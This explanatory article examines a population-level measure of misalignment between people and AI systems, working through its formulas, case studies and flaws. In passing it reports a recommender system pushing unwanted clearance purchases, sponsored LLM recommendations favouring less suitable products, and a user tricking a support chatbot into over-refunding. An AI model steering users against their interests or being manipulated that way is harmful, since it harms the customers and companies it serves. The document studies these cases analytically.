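# Measuring misalignment among many people and AI systems, issue by issue

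## Agents, issue areas, goals and weights

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Most writing on the subject treats alignment as a relation between one AI system and one human party, whether a user, a developer, or humanity as a whole. A smaller line of work measures misalignment in a population of people, organisations and AI systems. It measures how far the members' goals conflict on each issue, and gives more weight to a conflict when the parties care about the issue.

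For example, a customer uses a large retailer's app to order groceries for pickup. The app's recommender system, the AI that chooses which products to show, suggests familiar items and meals that go together. The customer saves time and the retailer makes a sale. Late one night, the same system leads the customer to buy clearance holiday items they do not need. The customer feels guilty and returns some of the items for a refund.

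Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) try out their model on this case in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*. The case has three agents and two issue areas, groceries and household goods. An *agent* is a person, an AI system or a body, such as a company, that counts as one member of the population under study. An *issue area* is a bounded matter on which agents can hold goals (Kierans and colleagues write "problem area"). A *goal* is what an agent wants in one issue area, and an agent may have none. A *weight* is a number from 0 to 1 for how much an agent cares about an issue area.

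| Agent | Goal for groceries | Weight | Goal for household goods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Convenience at a low price | 0.8 | Avoid impulse buying | 0.6 |
| Retailer | Increase net profits | 0.9 | Move inventory | 0.7 |
| Recommender system | Maximize checkout value | 1.0 | Maximize checkout value | 1.0 |

Each pair of goals also has a *conflict value*, from 0 (compatible) to 1 (mutually exclusive). For groceries, Kierans and colleagues set every pair at 0.1. For household goods, they set customer and retailer at 0.5, customer and recommender at 0.9, and retailer and recommender at 0.3. The refunds may explain the mild conflict between the retailer and its own recommender. In an earlier talk on the same case, *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen (2022) remarked that a better recommender would predict the refunds and never suggest those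 items.

Goals, conflict values and weights determine the *area score*, the misalignment of a population in one issue area. It is 0.09 for groceries and 0.42 for household goods. The *overall score* combines the area scores, here as an average of 0.26, which describes neither area very well. The researchers chose all the inputs by judgment, so these figures illustrate the method and don't measure an actual shop. The tension is real, though, and *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of advertising and subscriptions on language-model platforms, gives the example of a sponsored product comparison that favours a product less suited to the user.

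### With whom, on what, and how much

Whether the recommender is aligned can be determined only after specifying with whom and on which issue. It is nearly aligned with the customer on groceries but not on household goods, and the retailer would give a different answer from the customer's.

In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, a workshop paper from later in 2022, Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen worked through a larger case, Facebook's AI. Operatives of the Russian IRA, who spread propaganda on the platform, may benefit from the AI and consider themselves aligned with it. Facebook's employees and shareholders are largely aligned with it on maximizing corporate value, but some of them may be misaligned with it over their own social media use and its effect on their well-being. Americans on the right object that the system subverts free speech, while those on the left object that it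 amplifies disinformation. An AI can also be misaligned with the company that deployed it. The three researchers' earlier talk included a user who tricks a company's customer-service chatbot into refunding too much money, which makes the chatbot aligned with the user and misaligned with the company.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) draws on the economics of delegation, where one party acts on behalf of another, to argue that a claim of alignment must specify for whom, to what degree and by what standard. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) goes further and argues that alignment is not well defined, because human values differ between people, conflict, and change over time, and so supply no unique target.

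A population measure avoids part of this objection because it needs no single target and uses the conflicts themselves as data. However, it cannot distinguish good agreements from bad ones, so a population made up only of propagandists and their bots would score as well aligned. Somebody still has to decide whose goals to count, which is the kind of value choice Großmann has in mind.

The third missing part is how much each party cares. A revision of the workshop paper, *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen, 2023), considers two agents who agree on four goals out of five. Calling them "4/5ths aligned" seems wrong if the fifth goal is very important. Adding a few trivial goals that everyone shares would also raise the fraction without reducing the serious conflict. Weights are meant to fix both problems.

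The same difficulty had already come up in research on controversy. In 2017 Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan, in *Modeling Controversy within Populations*, measured *contention*, the chance that two randomly chosen people hold conflicting stances on a topic. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the British vote on leaving the European Union scored 1.00, and an online poll about the colours of a dress in a viral photograph scored 0.88. Contention alone barely distinguishes a decision about a country's future from a short-lived curiosity. Jang and colleagues therefore added a second dimension, importance, defined as the share of a population that a topic affects.

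In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) asked "where might one draw the threshold between 'not very well aligned' and 'misaligned'" for "prepotent" AI. They use this term for AI whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and which humanity could not stop. They answered that a prepotent system is misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment. That threshold suits a report on extinction, but it does not help with smaller conflicts, such as another of the 2022 workshop paper's examples, in which a child wants the household's voice assistant to play "Baby Shark" and a parent wants it to play anything else. Kierans and colleagues cite Critch and Krueger's question as a motivation and respond with a scale. They do not name a score at which a population becomes misaligned, so users of the scale have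 to set the threshold themselves.

### Pairs and populations

A *pairwise score* is the misalignment between two named agents, in one area or averaged over several. A population score averages the pairwise scores and can differ greatly from any of them. In the household goods example, with the weights included, the scores are 0.70 for customer and recommender, 0.32 for customer and retailer, and 0.25 for retailer and recommender. The area score is their mean, 0.42.

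The population score therefore depends on how many agents of each kind the population contains. Suppose we replace the one customer with 1,000, all of whom want to avoid impulse buying, and still count the retailer and the recommender as one agent each. Almost every random pair now consists of two customers who agree, so the area score drops to about 0.002, even though each customer's conflict with the recommender is as sharp as before. For someone who wants to know what an AI system does to its users, the pairwise score is the better place to start.

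In other uses, the measure is meant to depend on the population. A country may be badly split on taxation while the people of one progressive state largely agree on raising taxes. In the British referendum, measured contention was at its maximum nationally, where the vote was nearly even, but 0.15 in Gibraltar.

Pairwise scores reveal what Kierans and colleagues call "strange bedfellows", agents that are closely aligned in one area and strongly opposed in others. Political enemies may back the same policy because it suits them both, and a couple may fight over money but agree about how to bring up their children. The customer and the recommender are also strange bedfellows, with a conflict value of 0.1 in one area and 0.9 in the other. Neither "aligned" nor "misaligned" describes such a pair accurately, which is the main reason to score each area separately. A low conflict score in one area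 shows that two goals are compatible now, but not why or for how long. Political enemies who agree for convenience, for example, may disagree by the next vote.

Three older terms describe groups within a population. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 customers want to avoid impulse buying and 400 enjoy hunting for bargains. *Prevalence* is the share of a population that holds a given goal or value, so the first goal has a prevalence of 60%. *Fractionalization* is the chance that two randomly chosen members belong to different groups, here about 48%, regardless of how far apart the groups are. *Polarization* also depends on that distance, and is highest when a population splits into two large, distant groups. If the bargain hunters mind clearance offers only slightly less than the others do, polarization is low, but fractionalization is still about 48%.

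### Opinions, goals and behaviour

All of these scores can depend on whether they are computed from stated opinions, goals or behaviour. The customer might well say in a survey that impulse buying is a waste of money, but the purchase log shows a sale. A score based on the log would show the customer and the recommender in agreement, whereas Kierans and colleagues, who used goals, put the conflict at 0.9.

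The population model requires goals, which are the hardest of the three to observe. Großmann points out that nobody can observe intentions directly and that behaviour is incomplete evidence of them. Outcomes are even weaker evidence, because an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. For example, a customer might return an armchair because the recommender pushed an unwanted purchase, or only because they measured the room badly. Großmann advises specifying the relevant intention before looking at the result, since otherwise almost any bad result can pass for an unintended one.

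The word "goal" needs care when applied to AI systems. LaCroix argues that an AI system has no inherent values, only the objective function that people program into it. On that reading, "maximize checkout value" describes how the retailer built its recommender. Other researchers define alignment without referring to goals. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one conception in which a language model is aligned when its observable behaviour matches what its users or developers want.

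Behaviour can change while the interest behind it stays the same. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports tests of sponsored recommendations in twelve language models. Adding thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) to the user's prompt removed the sponsorship effect in every model, though the paper makes an exception for harmful sponsored products, a problem that educating users does not solve. A measure of behaviour would record a large improvement, but the sponsor presumably wants the sale as much as before. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues more generally that when developers have an interest in keeping users engaged, correcting a system's behaviour can improve its outputs without removing the conflict of interest, because the developer still has that interest and still controls the features that affect users.

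Opinions can also be misleading. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), people helped design AI agents to represent their preferences. How well an agent matched its person varied a good deal across scenarios and participants. An agent's explanation sometimes resembled the person's even when their final answers differed, so a measure that compared only stated reasons would have missed the disagreement. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because the scenarios were mostly unfamiliar and few participants would have held firm views on them.

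Kierans and colleagues leave open how anyone would learn an agent's goals. They also allow each agent at most one goal per area, but the same person may want to eat a cookie and want to eat less sugar. They suggest, as an untested hypothesis, splitting the area in two, one for consuming sugar and one for the experience of eating the cookie. Whoever draws the boundaries of issue areas has some influence over the scores, and Kierans and colleagues concede that these boundaries are hard to define when areas overlap or depend on one another.

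### From controversy to misalignment

The population model grew out of the work on contention. *Is Climate Change Controversial?* (Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan, March 2017) argued that the answer depends on the population, and compared polls of American adults with polls of American scientists. Jang and colleagues presented a fuller model, which added importance, at a conference that October. Dori-Hacohen, who co-wrote both papers, then applied the idea to AI with Aidan Kierans and Hananel Hazan, first in the February 2022 talk and later that year in the paper for a safety workshop at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They replaced stances on a topic with goals in a problem area, and added AI systems to the population. The 2023 revision outlined weights but left open whether they should measure how useful a goal is to an agent or how rigidly the agent holds it. The full model, with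 a weight for each agent in each area, simulations and two case studies, followed in 2024, and Kierans and colleagues published it in the proceedings of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in April 2025.

Proofs, simulations and experiments show how a misalignment score behaves when researchers control the inputs. Surveys and studies of the inputs test whether researchers can obtain real goals, conflict values and weights. Records of votes, wars and deployed AI agents show actual conflicts.

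## The chance that two agents conflict on one issue

The area score is an average over pairs. To compute it, take every pair of different agents in the population, look up the conflict value c of their two goals, add up the values and divide by the number of pairs. A population of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so

area score = (sum of c over all pairs) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

In the household goods case, the three conflict values average 0.57, and the weights lower the score to 0.42. Kierans and colleagues describe the area score as the probability that two different agents drawn at random have incompatible goals.

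### Partial agreement and missing goals

Suppose ten residents of a town disagree about the speed limit on its main road. Four want 20 miles per hour, four want 30 and two want 40. Two residents who want the same limit have a conflict value of 0 by definition. Someone judges that the value is 0.5 between 20 and 30 and between 30 and 40, and 1, meaning complete conflict, between 20 and 40.

The ten residents form 45 pairs. Sixteen pairs match a 20 with a 30 and add 16 × 0.5 = 8 to the sum. Eight pairs match a 30 with a 40 and add 8 × 0.5 = 4, and eight match a 20 with a 40 and add 8 × 1 = 8. The sum is 20, so the area score is 20/45, or 0.44. If every disagreement counted as a total conflict, the score would be 32/45, or 0.71. The residents' preferences are the same in both calculations, so the whole difference comes from the choice of conflict values.

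A value of 0.5 can mean two things, because Kierans and colleagues define c as the probability that two goals are incompatible but also write of "varying degrees of conflict". For a couple choosing a holiday, it could mean that their goals are wholly incompatible half of the time or that they are always half compatible. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. A population score of 0.5 is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean that half of all pairs are completely opposed or that every pair is partly opposed. Telling which is true requires looking at the individual pairs.

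If ten visitors who have no goal for the speed limit join the population, the score drops from 0.44 to 0.11. The model sets the conflict between no goal and any goal at 0, so the sum stays at 20 while the number of pairs rises to 190. In a large population where only a share s of the agents holds any goal, the score is about s² times the score among those who do.

This rule treats ignorance and indifference alike. Kierans and colleagues note that an agent may lack a goal because it is unaware of the area or because it is aware but wants nothing in particular. A resident who has not heard that the council plans to raise the limit counts the same as one who has heard and doesn't mind. The score on a new or obscure issue may be low only because few people know about it yet. One remedy is to compute the score among the agents who hold a goal and report their share of the population alongside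 it. Jang and colleagues did something similar for the British referendum, where the contention of 1.00 covers only people who voted for either side.

### From contention to the area score

The contention formula on which Kierans and colleagues built applies to people who each hold at most one stance on a topic, with every stance excluding every other. If the groups that hold the k stances have n₁, n₂, … nₖ members, and the whole population has n, then

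contention = (sum of 2nᵢnⱼ over all pairs of groups) ÷ n²

The factor of 2 is there because the draw can pick the two people in either order. People without a stance count toward n but add nothing to the sum. If only one stance exists in a population, contention is zero, however many people hold it.

Jang and colleagues then divided the result by its maximum, so that the scale runs from 0 to 1 for any number of stances. With k stances, the maximum is (k − 1)/k, reached when the groups are equally large and nobody is undecided. This is 0.5 for two stances, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), an audit of how the AI system Delphi responds to controversial political issues in the United States, uses the rescaled version. For two stances, the rescaled formula reduces to four times the product of their shares. In the British referendum, 51.9% voted to leave, and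 4 × 0.519 × 0.481 is 0.9986, which rounds to the 1.00 that Jang and colleagues reported.

Kierans and colleagues list four changes to this model: they replaced stances with goals, added AI systems, introduced problem areas to separate domains, and allowed both conflict and importance to vary by degree. Somewhat less of the mathematics is new than this list suggests. The earlier model already scored contention one topic at a time. The preprint by Dori-Hacohen and colleagues used a yes-or-no conflict function, but in their conference paper later in 2017, Jang and colleagues multiplied by a level of conflict. They said that adjusting this level extends the formula beyond exclusive stances, though they worked out only the exclusive case. The larger mathematical change is that each agent now places its own weight on each area, whereas importance in the 2017 model was a property of the topic in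 a population.

A fifth change, not on the list, is that Kierans and colleagues require the two agents to be different. Jang and colleagues drew two people with replacement, so they could pick the same person twice. They chose this for simplicity and noted that it makes little difference except in extremely small populations. For mutually exclusive goals, the formula from Kierans and colleagues has the same numerator as contention, but its denominator is n(n − 1) instead of n².

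### How high the score can go

The new denominator changes the maximum. Suppose n agents divide into k equal camps with mutually exclusive goals. Each agent has n − 1 possible partners, of whom n − n/k belong to other camps. The chance of drawing an opponent is therefore

(n − n/k) ÷ (n − 1) = n(k − 1) ÷ (k(n − 1))

The score is highest when the agents are split as evenly as possible among the k goals, because moving an agent from one group to another of equal or larger size always reduces the number of opposed pairs.

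| Number of agents | Highest score, two goals | Highest score, five goals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.556 | 0.889 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.808 |
| 1,000 | 0.5005 | 0.8008 |
| Limit for very large populations | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The published paper mistakenly gives the score's range as 0 up to, but not including, (k − 1)/k. Every entry above the last row of the table is larger than (k − 1)/k, and two agents with opposite goals score 1, twice the stated bound. In an appendix, Kierans and colleagues give the correct expression for the maximum score, n(k − 1)/(k(n − 1)), and its limit, but they treat the limit as an upper bound. The maximum approaches (k − 1)/k from above as the population grows.

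The mistake seems to have come from an earlier version of the paper. In the 2023 revision, Kierans and colleagues drew with replacement and divided by n², and the bound is correct for that formula. A 2024 version specifies a draw without replacement but still divides by n². The published version corrects the denominator but keeps the old bound.

Averages can also make the bound look right. If each agent picks one of k goals at random, the chance that two different agents pick different goals is exactly (k − 1)/k for any population size. The mean over many random populations will therefore approach this value, even though some populations fall above it and others below.

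The difference is negligible for a country or a large platform, but it matters in small groups such as the shopping case, which has only three agents. If all three goals excluded one another, the area score would be 1, above the stated bound of 0.67. Scores from groups of different sizes are also hard to compare. A couple who want opposite things score 1 and an evenly split nation scores 0.5, although each is as divided as it can be over two options.

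A score that stays below 1 can be defended on the grounds that many pairs in a two-way split agree. In an even referendum, for example, half of all random pairs of voters are on the same side. Kierans and colleagues offered a weaker defence in 2023, suggesting that the ceiling may be "a feature rather than a bug" because a population with incompatible goals is impossible to align fully. But if full alignment is impossible, the score should be unable to reach 0, which doesn't explain why it stays below 1.

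Rescaling creates its own problem, because adding a stance that almost nobody holds can sharply lower the score. Suppose 1,000 people divide evenly between two stances, so the rescaled contention is 1.00. If one of them adopts a third stance, the raw figure barely moves, from 0.500 to 0.501, but k rises to 3 and the maximum raw figure to 0.67, so the rescaled score drops to 0.75. Analysts who compare polls should therefore check how many answers each question offered. In the polling data that Dori-Hacohen and colleagues used to compare scientists with the public, the question on climate change had three explicit stances and all the others had two.

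### The same formula in the study of diversity

Biologists and economists had met the same problem earlier, in measuring how varied a population is. Rao (1980), in *Diversity and Dissimilarity Coefficients*, defined diversity as the average difference between two individuals drawn at random. The user first chooses a function d that gives the difference between any two kinds of individual, to suit the practical problem, and then averages it over the population. If kind i makes up a share pᵢ, the result is

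Q = sum of pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ over all i and j

Ecologists call Q Rao's quadratic entropy. With goals in place of kinds, and conflict values in place of differences, it is almost the area score. Rao's two draws are independent and can pick the same individual, so the exact relation is

area score = Q × n/(n − 1)

For the ten residents and their speed limit, Q is 0.40, and 0.40 × 10/9 gives the 0.44 found above.

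If all pairs of different goals conflict completely, Q becomes 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. Biologists call this the Gini–Simpson index, and economists call it fractionalization. *A Generalized Index of Fractionalization* reports that virtually all empirical work in economics on ethnic diversity uses this measure. If the pairs all share a lower conflict value, say 0.3, the area score is 0.3 times the chance that two different agents hold different goals, so conflict values add information only when they differ from pair to pair.

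The reason to include how much goals differ is the same as in ecology. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, object that the usual indices rate six species of barnacle as just as diverse as six dramatically different species. Fractionalization has the same defect when applied to goals. It gives the same score to a town split evenly between speed limits of 29 and 30 miles per hour as to one split evenly between banning cars and abolishing speed limits.

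When every agent has to hold a goal and all goals exclude one another, the formula becomes the Gini–Simpson index. Kierans and colleagues wrote in the 2023 revision that their formula resembles entropy in information theory and becomes identical to it if every agent has to hold a goal. Leinster and Cobbold place the Gini–Simpson index in the same family of entropies as Shannon's, the standard one in information theory, but the two have different values. For an even split between two goals, the Gini–Simpson index is 0.5 and the Shannon entropy is one bit.

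Leinster and Cobbold prefer to express diversity as an "effective number", which for Q is 1/(1 − Q). For goals, this is the number of equal, mutually exclusive camps that would produce the same Q. An even split gives 2 for two camps and 5 for five. The speed limit dispute gives 1.67, so the town is somewhat less divided than if it had two equal, opposed halves. This scale avoids the sudden drop that rescaling produces. When one person in 1,000 adopts a third stance, the effective number moves only from 2.000 to 2.004.

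### People, AI systems and copies

When a population includes both people and AI systems, a single average does not show whether the conflict lies among the people, among the AI systems or between the two. Rao's formula for a mixture of two populations separates them. Let h be the share of humans and a the share of AI systems, with h + a = 1. Then

H = h²H(hh) + 2haH(ha) + a²H(aa)

Here H(hh) is the average conflict between two humans, H(ha) between a human and an AI system, and H(aa) between two AI systems. The multipliers h², 2ha and a² are the shares of random pairs of each kind. The formula is exact when the two agents are drawn with replacement, and very nearly exact when they are drawn without replacement from a large population.

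Consider an online forum with 100 human members. Half of them want the forum to ban political posts, the other half want it to allow them, and the two goals exclude each other. The area score is 0.505. The operator then adds 900 copies of an AI moderator, all of which hold the goal of banning political posts. Humans are now a tenth of the population, and the formula gives

H = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0 = 0.095

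The score has fallen from about 0.50 to about 0.10, although no member has changed their mind and nobody has settled the dispute. Each of the 50 members who want political posts now faces 900 more opponents. The score fell because 81% of pairs now consist of two copies of the same moderator, which agree with each other.

In a worse case, the 900 copies want to close the forum, which no member wants, so every human is in complete conflict with every AI system. The score is 0.185, still far below the score before any AI system arrived.

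| Population of the forum | Human–human | Human–AI | AI–AI | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 members, evenly split | 0.505 | none | none | 0.505 |
| With 900 copies that want the ban | 0.505 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.095 |
| With 900 copies that want to close the forum | 0.505 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.185 |
| With 900 copies, half for the ban and half against | 0.505 | 0.50 | 0.501 | 0.501 |

As the number of identical copies grows, the area score tends to zero, whatever the copies want. An operator could therefore lower the score of any dispute by running more copies of one program. The three separate parts are less vulnerable to this. In the second row, the human–AI part is 0.50 whether the forum runs one copy or a million, though it would change if the forum ran several different AI systems and increased the number of copies of one of them.

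Rao also offered a two-part division into the diversity within populations and the difference between them. The difference between humans and AI systems is H(ha) minus the average of H(hh) and H(aa). Rao pointed out that this is guaranteed to be zero or more only if mixing two populations can never bring the diversity below the average of the two. Conflict values that people assign by judgment need not meet that condition. Suppose the AI moderators want to move political posts to a separate page, a compromise that conflicts at only 0.1 with either side's goal. H(hh) is about 0.5, H(aa) is 0 and H(ha) is 0.1, so the difference between humans and AI systems is −0.15. The members are closer to the moderators than to one another, but a negative difference is a confusing way to express this, and the three-part division is easier to read.

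The score depends on whether the 900 copies count as 900 agents or as one. If they count as one, the forum has 101 agents and a score of 0.505, the same as before. In an appendix, Kierans and colleagues advise giving all agents an equal chance in the draw, but that advice doesn't settle what counts as an agent. In their driving case study, with a population of 1,000 pedestrians and vehicles, they count each vehicle as an agent, even though many vehicles might run the same software.

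Counting each copy separately is reasonable for traffic, because each vehicle can hit somebody and the average over pairs resembles the chance that a random encounter on the road involves a conflict. It makes less sense for a dispute over policy. The 900 moderators get their goal from one source, and the developer could reverse it in all of them overnight with a single update. Copies that receive different instructions from different users may hold different goals and so have a better claim to be separate agents.

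The literature on diversity treats a similar choice as a matter of degree. Leinster and Cobbold's measures have a parameter q that sets how much the abundance of a species matters. If goals exclude one another, the effective number at q = 0 is the number of goals present, so the forum has 2 both before and after the copies arrive. The effective number falls from 2 to 1.22 at q = 1, and from 2 to 1.10 at q = 2, which corresponds to the area score. Leinster and Cobbold recommend plotting the result for every q. For a population with many AI copies, a wide gap between the two ends of the curve would be a sign that the score depends on headcount. But using q = 0 doesn't remove the need to decide what an agent is, because it counts a goal held by one agent as much as a goal held by half the population.

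### Other assumptions

Two agents with the same goal never conflict, by definition. This works only if each goal is worded as a state of the world. Two chess players who both want "to win" would get a conflict value of 0, so the analyst has to write their goals as "White wins" and "Black wins". Kierans and colleagues do this when they give a particular player winning a game as an example of a problem area. They made a mistake in a 2024 version of the driving case, where a car and a pedestrian both have the goal of avoiding a collision. Because the goals were the same, they left the conflict value out of the calculation and got a misalignment of 0.70 from the weights alone, instead of the 0 that their definition gives.

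The model also treats conflict as symmetric, with one value for each pair of goals regardless of who obstructs whom. In another case study, Kierans and colleagues describe a forum with an American user, an Italian user and an AI moderator trained mostly on American data. The moderator may treat views on gun control that are ordinary in Italy as extreme and delete the Italian user's posts. That stops the user from taking part fully, while the user does little to stop the moderator from moderating. Leinster and Cobbold do not require symmetry in their measures, and note that pushing a load up a slope takes more work than pushing it down. An area score could easily use separate values for each direction, but the average of the two would be the same for a one-sided conflict of 0.8 and 0 as for a mutual conflict of 0.4 in each direction. Identifying who bears the conflict would require keeping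 the two values separate.

The model leaves out power for much the same reason. The moderator can delete users' posts and users can't remove the moderator, but each agent is equally likely to be drawn. The model also counts all pairs equally, including pairs that will never meet. A researcher could give powerful agents more draws, but the result would no longer be the chance of conflict between two random members of the population, and the researcher would need a numerical measure of power.

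The score describes conflict at one moment. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) argues for treating alignment as a dynamic and social process, because interactions among agents can amplify misalignment. In one of its examples, several AI agents share the objective of delivering aid effectively, but differences in their values could lead to political tension or harm. If aid delivery were the only issue area, these agents would score 0 until the tension broke out. Adding an area for the disputed values would reveal the problem earlier, but only if someone anticipated it. Kierans and colleagues note that users can easily edit the list of areas as people's concerns change. Repeating the measurement would then record how conflict develops, though the model cannot predict it.

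Finally, each agent has at most one goal per area. The general model of 2017 allowed a person to hold two conflicting stances. Because the draw could pick the same person twice, that person could even be in conflict with themselves. Jang and colleagues left this possibility out because they considered it very hard to estimate. Kierans and colleagues would instead split the area, as in the cookie example.

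Issues can't always be split cleanly. Kierans and colleagues observe that "not running a stop sign" could combine obeying the law, reducing collision risk and behaving predictably. A driver who rolls slowly through the sign breaks the law but is still predictable, while one who speeds through it does none of the three.

A split can also hide a conflict. Suppose the person with the cookie has an AI health coach whose only goal is that they eat less sugar. The two agree in the sugar area, and the coach has no goal in the area for the experience of eating the cookie, so the score is 0 in both. They will still clash over whether the person eats the cookie, but the score includes that clash only if someone also gives the coach a goal in the second area. Even then, the score leaves out the person's conflict with themselves, because the model only compares different agents.

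## Combining issues into one score, and what the score hides

To describe a population that disagrees about several things, Kierans and colleagues combine the area scores into one overall score. They first adjust each conflict for how much the two parties care. If two agents give an area the weights w₁ and w₂, then

pairwise score = c × √(w₁ × w₂)

The square root is the geometric mean of the two weights. The area score averages the pairwise scores over all pairs of agents, and the overall score averages the area scores over all areas. Because of the weights, the result is no longer the chance that two random agents hold incompatible goals. For example, a pair with incompatible goals who each give the matter a weight of 0.5 adds only 0.5 to the sum.

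Kierans and colleagues explain in an appendix that they use the geometric mean for weights because it captures the "middle ground" between two agents and lowers the score when one cares a lot and the other very little. It is also less affected by extreme values than the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) and stays on the same scale as the weights. They use the arithmetic mean for the areas so that every area counts equally and only the weights make one matter more than another. An improvement in one area therefore offsets an equal decline in another. For example, a recommender that pushes more clearance goods could offset the effect on its score with better grocery suggestions.

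They also let an agent's weights sum to more than 1, so a parent can give 1.0 to a child's health and 1.0 to the child's schooling. When they made the weights sum to 1, the scores depended more on the number of areas than on anyone's priorities. Suppose two people disagree completely about m areas and care equally about each. Every weight is then 1/m, so every area score is 1/m and so is their average. The same total disagreement scores 0.5 with two areas and 0.125 with eight, because the weights are divided by the number of areas and the average divides by it again. Adding the area scores instead of averaging them would also have solved this, since the two people would then score 1 however many areas there were. The drawback of letting weights sum to more than 1 is that a 0.5 from one party has to mean as much as a 0.5 from another.

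### The shopping case by hand

The goals, weights and conflict values for the customer, the retailer and the recommender system give these pairwise scores:

| Pair | Groceries | Household goods |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and retailer | 0.1 × √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.085 | 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.324 |
| Customer and recommender | 0.1 × √(0.8 × 1.0) = 0.089 | 0.9 × √(0.6 × 1.0) = 0.697 |
| Retailer and recommender | 0.1 × √(0.9 × 1.0) = 0.095 | 0.3 × √(0.7 × 1.0) = 0.251 |
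| Average (area score) | 0.090 | 0.424 |

The overall score is (0.090 + 0.424)/2, or 0.26.

The formula published by Kierans and colleagues counts each pair of agents twice. It divides by n(n − 1), the number of ordered pairs, which is 6 for three agents because "customer, retailer" and "retailer, customer" are separate entries. The household scores sum to 1.272, so the (rounded) result is 2 × 1.272/6 = 0.424. Their conflict tables list each pair only once, and adding the three listed scores and dividing by 6 gives half the correct scores, 0.21 for household goods and 0.13 overall.

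The customer and the recommender have a score of 0.70 on household goods, but averaging over pairs and then over areas gives an overall score of 0.26.

### The self-driving car

In the other case study, a self-driving car meets a pedestrian unexpectedly and has to make an emergency manoeuvre. Kierans and colleagues took the scenario from CARLA, a driving simulator with a public competition, and used eight issue areas, one for each kind of event that the competition penalizes. The car and the pedestrian both want to avoid all of these events, so they should score 0 in every area under the model's rule that identical goals never conflict. The researchers instead assume that the two may conflict over how to avoid an incident, and try several levels of conflict. The figures below use the highest level, a conflict value of 1 in every area.

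The car's weights come from the competition's scoring rules, CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*. Each infraction multiplies a car's score by a coefficient, such as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.80 for running a stop sign. Each of the car's weights is 1 minus the corresponding coefficient. The researchers estimated the pedestrian's weights themselves.

| Area | Car's weight | Pedestrian's weight | Pairwise score |
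|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Running a red light | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Blocking the route | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Keeping an appropriate speed | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Failing to yield | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Average | | | 0.21 |

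Averaging therefore reduces a complete conflict over whether the car hits the pedestrian to a score of 0.21. The score falls further when Kierans and colleagues simulate populations of 1,000 agents with varying shares of cars and pedestrians. Agents of the same type agree with each other, so even in an evenly mixed population only about half of all pairs conflict, and the overall score is 0.11, the highest for any mix.

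Kierans and colleagues attributed these low scores to the many areas with low weights. To confirm this, they repeated the calculation with every weight set to 1, which raised the score of the even mix to 0.50. The explanation is correct, but it is also concerning. The pedestrian's lack of interest in stop signs doesn't affect how badly the two conflict over a collision, and it lowers the overall score only because the score averages the two areas together.

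### Adding and repeating areas

Suppose an analyst adds eight areas in which the car and the pedestrian agree completely, such as keeping the car's horn working. The scores still sum to 1.70, but the number of areas doubles to 16. The average therefore halves to 0.11, even though the pedestrian is in as much danger as before.

Trivial agreements still lower the score despite the weights, which were supposed to stop them from hiding a serious conflict. The weights make a serious conflict count for more than a mild one, but an area that hardly anyone cares about adds as much to the denominator as any other. Kierans and colleagues include only areas that interest at least one agent, but a weight of 0.01 from one agent is enough to meet that condition.

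Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of areas would largely solve the problem of trivial areas. In the car case, the geometric means of the two sides' weights sum to 1.70 across the eight areas. With full conflict, the scores also sum to 1.70, so the result is 1.00. Adding eight areas of agreement, each with a weight of 0.01 on both sides, would lower it only to 0.96. But this version measures only the share of their concerns that two parties disagree about, so two people who disagree about everything but don't care much about any of it would also score 1.00.

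Repeating an area with severe conflict has the opposite effect. If the analyst lists both "hitting a pedestrian" and "injuring a person on foot", with the same weights and full conflict, the average rises from 0.21 to 0.27. With ten versions of the collision area, it reaches 0.47. Listing the stop sign twice lowers the average to 0.20. An analyst can produce the same effects unintentionally by describing some matters in more detail than others. For example, CARLA's rules distinguish three kinds of collision, while another list might have only one.

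Designers of AI benchmarks have the same difficulty, because a benchmark that combines many tasks may include several that are nearly alike. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) presents a way to make near-duplicates share weight. It names voting advice applications, which match voters to parties through a list of political questions, as a possible use. The method starts from a distance between any two items and places each item at the centre of a ball of fixed radius. Every point inside the balls contributes an equal amount of weight, which is split equally among the items whose balls contain that point. An item far from all others gets all the weight from its ball, while two items in nearly the same place split theirs. Every item keeps some weight, similar items get similar weights, and adding a near-copy of one item hardly affects the weights of distant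 items.

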